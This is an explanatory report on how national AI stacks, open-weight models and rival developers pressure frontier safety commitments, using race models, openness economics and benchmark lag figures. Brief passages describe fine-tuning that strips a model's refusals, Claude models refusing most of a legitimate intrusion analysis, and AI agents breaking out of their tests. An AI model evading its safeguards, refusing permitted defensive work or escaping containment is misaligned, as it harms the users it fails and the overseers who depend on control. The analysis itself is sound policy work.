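# National AI stacks, open-weight models and the pressure they put on frontier AI safety

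## What national AI stacks, open weights and safety commitments are

A national AI stack is the portion of the energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications needed to build and run AI that a country controls itself. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments fund their own computing and models because they fear depending on foreign suppliers. Companies that trail the leaders release open-weight models because free downloads attract users. Leading AI companies and some governments cite both national stacks and open-weight models as reasons they cannot slow down or accept binding safety rules, arguing that someone else will build or publish dangerous AI anyway.

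That argument depends on who is ahead and by how much. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A follower is a developer or country whose best model is behind the frontier. The follower's lag, which is also the leader's lead, is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it.

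### The layers of a stack

AI is often described as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds data, as well as talent, capital, research, governance and security, which it thinks policy discussions tend to neglect. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses Singh and Sengupta's four pillars: data, compute (the hardware for training and running models), models and norms. Norms include safety protocols, so on this view a government may want its own stack partly to write its own safety rules.

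Control of any one layer comes in degrees. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction and formal rights of access) from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe the infrastructure and act on it. Weak control of a lower layer also weakens control of the layers above it. A ministry may own a data centre and the model running in it, but have little practical control over either if a foreign government can stop the supply of chips. The term "sovereign compute" blurs the distinction between legal and operational sovereignty because it covers any AI computing capacity that a state funds, owns or has guaranteed access to. Guaranteed access depends on the guarantor keeping its promise.

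The United States comes closest to having a complete stack. It has the leading model developers, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and the big cloud providers, and according to CSET it controls 75% of the world's AI computing, compared with China's 15%. But South Korean firms are the dominant suppliers of advanced AI memory, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and one aim of the federal AI Action Plan of 2025 is to depend less on foreign supply chains.

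China also has something at every layer of the stack, but it is weak in chips. It matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Its laboratories have made up some of the shortfall from abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing and smuggled chips for another fifth. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop the remote access. Domestic substitutes are developing slowly. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot yet produce the most advanced kind, and only a fifth of the high-end memory made by the Chinese firm CXMT is usable. But the bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could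 supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, so the shortfall may not last.

The United Arab Emirates has a dependent stack despite having plenty of money. Its main computing companies are the state-backed G42 and G42's cloud division, Core42. A US rule of July 2026 lets both buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains that after that date they must either have become US companies, a term the rule doesn't define, or get new approval. Switching from Nvidia to AMD or Qualcomm would not help, because those chips need the same approval. Much of the software also comes from American companies, namely OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes how Emirati leaders could have to choose between keeping control of G42 and keeping access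 to the chips.

The US had political reasons for easing chip exports to the UAE. The Commerce Department cited the country's help in the war against Iran, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Its neighbours' access to chips also depends on decisions in Washington. WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) describes how Washington first prohibited major chip exports to the Gulf, then allowed Saudi Arabia and the UAE up to 35,000 chips each, then approved 300,000 for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centres owned by American companies. US policy can also become less favourable to the Gulf. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) suggests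 could encourage home-grown development.

Even if independence is out of reach, governments can pursue a more modest goal. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that most of them want what it calls agency, meaning enough choice to act on their own interests and some protection if a supplier cuts them off. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch".

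Open-weight models partly address that fear, because nobody can switch off a model that a country has already copied, but they supply only one layer of the stack. CSET gives the example of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, which sells foreign governments packages of Chinese models and hardware that run on their own premises. The buyer hosts the system but still relies on China for the technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *towards european open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that Europe would swap one dependency for another by using Chinese models uncritically.

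### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does what its developer wants. They are expensive to produce, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send in queries. The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the training data, code and weights so that others could rebuild it. An open-weight model has public weights, but its data and training code may stay private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" because many releases that companies advertise as "open source" leave out the data or the full code.

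According to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness has reduced Chinese companies' revenue but brought them trust and users around the world.

Nobody can recall weights after release because they are a file, and each copy works without the original. Within hours, copies may be on thousands of machines that the developer does not own. If the developer then discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas the developer of a closed model can patch the model or take it offline.

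Monitoring fails for a related reason. Queries to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where the company can log them, refuse them and ban the sender. An open-weight model runs on anyone's hardware, so the developer never sees the queries, as an article in Just Security (2024) pointed out. The model's own refusals are also weak protection. They are stored in the numbers the user downloads, and a short round of further training on new data, called fine-tuning, can remove them at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards this way by accident. Licences are a poor substitute for these safeguards. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

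Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, so not everyone who can download them can run them. Governments can also restrict future releases, though this does not recall weights that are already public. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of its largest and best models, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises quick licensing for more.

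### What a safety commitment asks of a developer

A safety commitment is a pledge, company framework, law or agreement that makes training or release depend on tests and safeguards. In a typical company framework, the developer names in advance the abilities it worries about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards (such as tighter security for the weights or filters on what users can ask) or hold the model back. Some commitments also cover pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets whoever made the commitment relax it because of what rivals do. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that company frameworks were voluntary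 and very uneven, and that outsiders had no way to verify them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, recommends the same core precautions for open and closed models and emphasizes what happens before release, because little can be done afterward.

### How rivals might weaken these commitments

An outsider is a developer or state that a given commitment does not bind. Four claims describe how outsiders could put pressure on those who are bound.

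One claim concerns money. A customer who can run a cheap open-weight model on its own machines may stop paying for a closed one. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, called companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "definitely vulnerable" to this. National stacks can add to the loss if governments buy from domestic suppliers, as President Macron has urged Europe to do. A company that spends heavily ahead of its income then finds it harder to afford extra months of testing or refusals that annoy customers. For the claim to hold, the lost revenue must be large and managers must respond by cutting safety.

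Outsiders may also shrink the lead. A developer eight months ahead of its nearest rival can, in principle, use up to eight months for safety work and still release first, but only two months if its lead is two. One way to shorten a lead is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This takes far less computing than starting from scratch. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. However, a follower that advances by copying the leader may slow down when the leader does, so the leader could delay a release by a month and lose less than a month of its lead.

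Another claim is that restraint is pointless because the danger will be available anyway. Özcan and colleagues observed that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The cautious company may then reason that releasing its own model would add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This reasoning is sound only if the other model is as capable in the dangerous respect, and it largely leaves out timing. If a rival will publish in six months, holding back still gives hospitals and software firms six months to prepare.

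The last claim is that each additional state or company that can train a powerful model is one more party that an agreement must include. Amodei accepts that his proposed mandatory safety tests would have to be global and include the Chinese government. Stanford's memo adds that commitments framed around catastrophe have little appeal in many countries where jobs, development and dependence on foreign firms are more pressing concerns. A national stack that relies on foreign technology may matter less here than its size suggests, because a government whose flagship computing companies could lose their licence-free access to American chips in April 2027 has little freedom to act independently.

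Open weights and national stacks do not exert all four kinds of pressure equally. A model that a state trains in secret for its army does not compete for customers or give criminals a tool, but it could still overtake a cautious leader. Amodei fears that more than the misuse of public models.

### The claims on the other side

Cheap open models may reduce the incentive to race. Companies and states hurry partly because they expect the winner to have something nobody else has. If everyone can download a near-equivalent a few months later, coming first is worth less, and there is less to gain from cutting corners to get there. Stanford's memo similarly suggests that the stakes of frontier competition may fall for many countries where open-source and fast-follower models stay competitive. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the short lag, since it gives the leader less time to be careful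 but also less reason to hurry. The lag alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Supporters of openness also want power spread out. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and some twenty others, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released. But its signatories are more afraid of having only a handful of closed providers, each a single point of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also raises the concern that a few dominant firms would come to write their own regulations. If that is right, safety rules that favour closed models could entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain.

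Another argument for open weights is that they help outside researchers and defenders. Anyone can look for flaws in the model and develop safeguards without the developer's permission. Defenders can also use it for work that closed models refuse. Brookings cites Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse an intrusion in July 2026 after Claude models had refused much of the job. Amodei doubts that access favours defenders in general. He thinks attackers may have the advantage in biology, because they might make a virus quickly while a vaccine programme takes years.

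The growing number of parties might also help safety. Stanford's memo suggests that governments may care more about shared dangers once powerful models are widespread and the damage reaches their own infrastructure. The United States might also offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety commitments, though the memo doubts that many countries would trust the offer.

Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic charges for access to closed models, and Nvidia supplies the chips that open ones run on. Von Thun thinks many of the safety worries are sincere but that commercial considerations also play a large part. That seems fair to both camps, and it is a reason to look for evidence from outside them.

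The evidence is of several kinds. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about a race, but not whether those assumptions hold. Benchmarks measure how far followers lag behind the leader on the tasks they contain. Inventories count the computing capacity that states have bought or announced, which can differ considerably from the capacity in use. Counterfactual studies estimate how far followers would get without the leader's chips, outputs and published ideas. Safety tests show what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, but not how many people will try to use it that way. The texts of commitments show what companies and governments have left themselves free to do. Case reports give the most direct evidence of what they did when a rival appeared, but a company that sped up after a rival's release might have done so anyway.

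## Formal models of races, openness and partial agreements

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical version of the claim that outsiders weaken safety by shrinking the leader's lead. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, with the AI working with probability s and causing a disaster with probability 1 − s.

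A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and the larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most 1 point in the race by dropping all its precautions, which is a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 20.

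The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team picks the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because its own win is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

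The case closest to the argument about leads is the one where all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety level s, and the second team's hostility towards it is e. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. A leader 0.6 ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1) runs a 40% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.3, the risk is 70%.

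In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses safety x/k, where k = en − e + 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. These are the formulas for all three cases (safety never exceeds 1):

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability x | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
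| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) to that |

Take two fully hostile teams (n = 2, e = 1) that know everything about each other, with µ = 2. The last formula gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. Doing the same for other cases at µ = 2 gives:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
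| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because the average lead, µ/(n+1), shrinks as teams are added. At µ = 2, it is two-thirds with two teams and one-third with five. Less enmity always lowers the risk. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

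Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model, since a leader who can't see a close rival has no particular reason to panic about it. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be transparent about what their models can do. Downloadable models and public leaderboards push the real contest toward the case where teams know each other's capabilities, which is the riskiest when enmity is high. Companies still hide their unreleased models, however. The paper does note that secrecy hinders the trust teams need to agree on something better than the equilibrium.

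The formula Δ/e also expresses an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in words in 2024. He thought that a healthy American lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed Washington would want to use its lead that way. The race model assumes this too. Every team in it understands the odds of disaster and wants to avoid one, so a team with a lead automatically uses it for safety. A leader that thought the risk was negligible would not do so, and a longer lead would not improve safety.

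The model's main result depends on the assumptions that capabilities are fixed in advance and independent of one another, and that there is one finishing line and one prize. These assumptions poorly describe a follower that learns from the leader. If 40% of whatever the leader achieves leaks to its rival, a leader who gives up 10 points of speed loses only 6 points of lead, so safety reduces its lead by less than in the model. A team that expects to copy the winner's system within months also has less to fear from losing, which lowers enmity (e). Copying therefore shrinks both the lead (Δ) and e, so safety could rise or fall. If the lead halves from 0.6 to 0.3 and enmity halves from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. However, e does not fall if the first powerful AI immediately gives its owner a decisive advantage, because the loser has no time to copy anything.

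### Whether openness speeds up the race

Bostrom, one of the three creators of the race model, returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that more openness looks mostly good in the short term, but that its later effects depend on what people are open about. Sharing safety methods and being open about goals are plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Sharing code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that nobody can win while using a safety method that takes time or limits performance.

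Bostrom's argument concerns the Δ half of the formula, since published code shortens the lead that a slow safety method would use up. The argument is informal and depends on the assumption that openness helps those behind more than it helps the leader. This assumption fits followers that learn from the leader. But the argument largely leaves out how hard the leader tries to win, which openness can also affect.

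*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument that coming first is worth less if others can soon have the same thing and applies it to stolen weights. It adds that losing also hurts less when weights can be stolen, so better security could make both sides race harder. The race model's advice is also mixed here, since it recommends sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity.

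*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, 2024) uses a small economic model to formalize the idea that openness dampens racing. One company sells a closed model, and everyone else can use the best open model for free, so customers will pay only for the extra value the closed model gives them. Let f(x) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost x to train. If the open model cost x and the closed model cost y, the company earns f(y) − f(x) per customer per day.

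Suppose, for illustration, that the open model is worth 4 dollars a day to a customer, the company's current model 6, and a planned upgrade 10. The company can charge 2 dollars a day now and 6 after upgrading, so over 100 days the upgrade brings in an extra 400 dollars per customer. A slightly better open model wouldn't change that gain, because it would lower the price of the old and new models equally. Now suppose an open model worth 8 dollars a day will appear after day 50. Without the upgrade, the company earns 2 dollars a day for 50 days and then nothing, for a total of 100. If it upgrades immediately, it earns 6 dollars a day for 50 days and then 2, for a total of 400. The upgrade now adds only 300 dollars, so the company has less reason to pay for it. Taylor concludes that, in general, better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

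Commenters on Taylor's post point out that the same open model also puts the company under time pressure. A company that knows a free model as good as its own is coming will want to release something better before its customers leave. One commenter imagines a company that would rather not push the frontier as fast as it can. It would most like to go slowly, with no open model threatening its income. Its second choice is to go fast to stay ahead of the open models, and its last is to go slowly and go bankrupt. A good open model makes the first choice impossible, so the company speeds up.

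The commenter accepts that this needs a nonlinearity, and bankruptcy is an obvious one. In the example, the income of a company that stands still falls from 2 dollars to zero. For Taylor's company that is only a loss of 2 dollars, but a company with salaries and data centres to pay for may not survive it. Both sides can therefore be right, because expecting strong open models could discourage investors from funding the next closed model while making already committed companies hurry. Another reply adds that founders tend to believe they will succeed, so the discouragement may take a long time to work.

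Taylor's result depends on the assumptions that there is only one closed company and that open models don't make closed ones easier to train. Taylor acknowledges both simplifications. Competition between identical closed models would push prices toward zero and reduce the incentive further, though in practice companies avoid some of this by specialising. The second assumption is a bigger problem for the result, because a follower that learns from published weights can build its next model more cheaply. One commenter applies this to governments. A state that had given up on catching up might study an open model, find itself near the frontier and start spending heavily. Low prices would not deter it, because it wants security rather than sales.

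The incentive to upgrade is weaker if the open developer learns from the closed leader. Suppose the open model reaches 8 dollars only because its developer learned from the closed company's upgrade. If the company doesn't upgrade, it can keep charging 2 dollars for all 100 days and earn 200. Upgrading still brings in 400, so it now adds 200 dollars, down from 300 when the open model was coming anyway. A lone leader therefore has an extra reason to wait if its followers learn from it, but this reason disappears if they can learn from a second leader.

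### Why followers publish, and whom secrecy delays

Taylor takes the open model as given. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask why a developer would publish one during a race. In their setup, a developer that opens its model gets benefits from outsiders, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study and build on the model. Each developer cares about its own position minus that of its best rival, so it opens its model if the help it gets is worth more than the boost to whichever rival is then strongest.

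This gives followers more reason to publish than leaders have. If a leader is at 10 and a follower is at 4 (again made-up numbers), the follower might gain 2 from outside help by publishing, while the leader learns little from the weaker model and gains 0.5. The gap narrows by 1.5. If the leader publishes, it might also gain 2, but the follower gains 4, so the leader keeps its model closed. Followers would publish even if they did not want to undermine anyone's safety rules, and appeals to caution may have little effect on them.

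The result depends on how much rivals gain from an opened AI model. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore improve on the two formal models above by including learning between rivals, but only from AI models that their owners chose to open. They leave out distillation of closed models. They also leave out danger and define a good outcome for society as the most total scientific progress, so their model can explain why companies publish but can't be used to judge whether they should.

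Governments can change these incentives. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer would react to such rules. The developer chooses how open its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator sets a threshold for counting as open. Below the threshold, the developer pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the duties that open models avoid. Another company, the specialist, then adapts the model for a particular use, and the two divide the revenue. Greater openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve but reduces the share of revenue the developer can claim.

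If revenue is split equally and running costs are a tenth, the paper's formula implies that the specialist adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model and 0.175 to that of a half-open one. That help matters to a developer with a weak model that few people would pay for. A strong model earns plenty by itself, so its developer generally prefers to keep it closed even without regulation. The regulator therefore needs a larger penalty to get a strong model opened than a weak one. Qiu and colleagues also find that the model's starting performance determines whether changing the penalty or changing the threshold has more effect.

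This result comes from assuming a single developer with no rivals. The specialist learns from the developer's model, but it is a business partner and never overtakes the developer. The formal model therefore supports the expectation that the strongest AI models will stay closed, but it doesn't show whether open followers make the leader less careful.

A leader might still keep its model closed for safety, hoping to delay misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who would be delayed. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, but a hospital's security team probably can't. If attackers find a substitute sooner, keeping the model closed may delay defenders for longer than attackers.

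In the model, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate a per year and defenders at a rate d, so their average waits are 1/a and 1/d years. Future access is discounted at a rate r. Adversaries' discounted time with access is a/(r(a + r)), and for defenders d replaces a in the formula. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage exactly when a is greater than d. Commey's baseline sets a at 0.95 and d at 0.70, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With r at 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

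Even if a is greater than d, it might be wrong to release the AI model. Publication is irreversible, and it most helps opportunists, the people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, because they have hardly any access to substitutes. In the simplest version of the formal model, release becomes better than controlled access once a passes rθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the advantage of control when adversaries have no substitutes, divided by the total harm they would do with immediate access. If θ is 0.5, release is better when adversaries would expect a substitute within about 2.9 years. If θ is 0.9, it is better only when they would expect one within four months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however soon they would expect one.

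Commey also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model before the public. The head start counts only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With a one-year window and the baseline speeds, the chance of that is about 70%. If defenders take an average of two years to deploy and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, the chance falls to 11%, and it would still be 11% with an unlimited window.

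The full model compares four policies: controlled access, a window for defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Under the baseline assumptions, the window does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights are best in 44%, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how widely the assumptions vary. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases over a narrow range and 32% over a wide one. The model is useful for its list of things to measure, and nobody has yet measured a or d.

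The formal model assumes that people find substitutes independently and at a steady rate, so it fits badly when followers learn from the leader. A follower's open-weight release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, which narrows the gap between them. The rate, a, should also depend on the leader, because it includes distillation, which requires a model to distil. If the leader withholds a model completely and its followers slow down as a result, secrecy gains more time than the formula suggests. Offering the model through a website with weak checks on its users gains less.

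### Agreements that not everyone joins

In most of these models, a leader acting alone has limited room for caution. Leaders might do better by agreeing to hold back together, but they need a reason to keep the agreement. The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem for pollution in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because no world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that many countries will join such a treaty only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway. When cooperation could achieve a lot, only a few join, because the rest do better by enjoying the benefits without joining.

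In an illustrative example, three leading AI companies each choose whether to hold back. A company that holds back loses 6, for instance in sales, but makes the world safer, which is worth 4 to each of the three companies. Holding back alone would leave a company 2 worse off, so none holds back. If all three held back, each would gain 12 and lose 6, leaving it 6 better off.

Outsiders can cancel a share x of the agreement's benefit by publishing or building some of what the leaders are holding back. The agreement is then worth having only if 12(1 − x) is greater than 6, which means x must be below one half. The table shows each company's net gain without outsiders and with outsiders who cancel 30% of the benefit.

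| Companies holding back | x = 0: a company that holds back | x = 0: a company that doesn't | x = 0.3: a company that holds back | x = 0.3: a company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −0.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6 | (none) | 2.4 | (none) |

Without outsiders, the agreement among all three companies is unstable. If one leaves, the other two continue because each still gains 2 by doing so, and the company that left gets 8 instead of 6. In the stable outcome, two companies hold back and the third benefits from their restraint without holding back itself.

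With x at 0.3 the agreement is worth much less, but all three companies stay in. If one leaves, the other two would lose 0.4 each by continuing, so they stop, and the company that left ends up with nothing instead of 2.4. This happens whenever x is between a quarter and a half. Above a half, the agreement has no value left. The model is a small example of Barrett's result. Moderate outside pressure removes most of the value of an agreement between leaders, but it also removes the temptation to cheat on it.

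The companies could also try to stabilise the more valuable agreement, which includes all three. They might declare that it lapses if any company leaves, so that leaving brings 0 instead of 8. This threat is weak because the remaining two would be better off keeping the agreement. A penalty for leaving is more convincing. Barrett's later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with countries outside it. If members of an AI agreement could impose a loss of 3 on a company that left, perhaps through its supply of chips, leaving would bring 5 and staying 6.

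States would also need to be able to tell who was cheating. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limit on advanced AI could be verified and whether states would accept the monitoring. In the race model, rivals also learn from inspections how close they are to each other, which raises the risk if the agreement later collapses and the race resumes.

The result about outsiders assumes that x and the cost of holding back are both fixed. Fixing the cost favors the agreement, because the cost could rise if customers move to the outsiders' models. If it rises from 6 to 9, the agreement fails once x passes a quarter. The size of x also depends on what the companies have agreed to. A promise not to release a model that can help design a pathogen loses most of its value if an outsider publishes an equally capable one, while a promise to stop a company's own AI agents from breaking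 out of their tests keeps nearly all of its value.

If outsiders learn from the leaders, x depends on the agreement itself. Suppose outsiders working at full speed would cancel 60% of the benefit, which is enough to make the agreement fail. If half of that effect depends on copying the leaders' new models, then holding back reduces x to 0.3, and each leader gains 2.4. A leader that deserted would then do extra damage by giving outsiders something new to learn from. How much outsiders depend on leaders is therefore one of the most important factors in whether a partial agreement could work, and it may change over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build very advanced systems on widely available hardware, and as that happens x would rise whatever the leaders did.

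## Benchmark evidence on how far behind the followers are

In the formal models, the leader's lead is a known number. In practice, people estimate it from test scores, and their estimates for 2026 range from a little over one month to nearly a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they measure rather than disagreement about the AI models.

### Looking backward and looking forward

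If a follower's best model scores 60% on some test today, the backward-looking gap is the time since a frontier model first scored 60%. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the frontier's current score. Past results give the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. Most published gaps are backward-looking.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, dates each gap between a leading model and its follower by the follower's release, because the length of the gap is not known until then. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of its scores with R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Dating gaps by the leader's release would make recent ones look too short, because the figures would leave out every gap that was still open.

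A sudden jump at the frontier immediately lengthens the forward-looking gap but doesn't change the backward-looking gap, because the follower's score still matches the same earlier frontier model. The lead in the race model, Δ, is closer to the forward-looking gap, since a leader deciding how long to spend on safety needs to know when its rival will catch up. After a jump, the usual backward-looking figure can make the leader seem under more pressure than it is.

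### From scores to months

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a technique from exam statistics called item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and each model has a capability C. The model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all these values to the known scores together, so a model can be included without taking every test.

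In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an ECI score of roughly 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of roughly 144.6. The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the 7.4-point gap is equivalent to about six months. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, GPT-5.2 should score 60% and DeepSeek-V3.2 should score 25%.

This conversion depends on which model is treated as the leader. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 at the time, with a score of 154.0, and using it instead gives a gap of 9.4 points, or seven and a half months. Comparing release dates gives the same lag. OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 144.9, came out in April 2025, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2 reached nearly the same level.

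The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.8 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 and 141.0 to 147.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Within these ranges, the lag could be anywhere from about one month to 13 months. Both extremes are unlikely, because they require the two estimates to be wrong in opposite directions. New test results also shift the scores, but tend to shift them together. In a later Epoch AI table, both models score nearly two points higher, and the difference between them is 7.3 points.

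### The lag in general capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January. These figures are hard to reconcile with the conversion above, because at 15 points a year, 8 points is more than six months.

Part of the difference arises because the frontier advances in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. No frontier model had exactly that score. The next one up, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier, and the next one down, GPT-5, more than eight months earlier. If the frontier had risen smoothly between those two, it would have passed 151.6 about seven months before Kimi K2.6 came out. All three gaps are longer than four months, so Epoch's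 average looks low for that spring.

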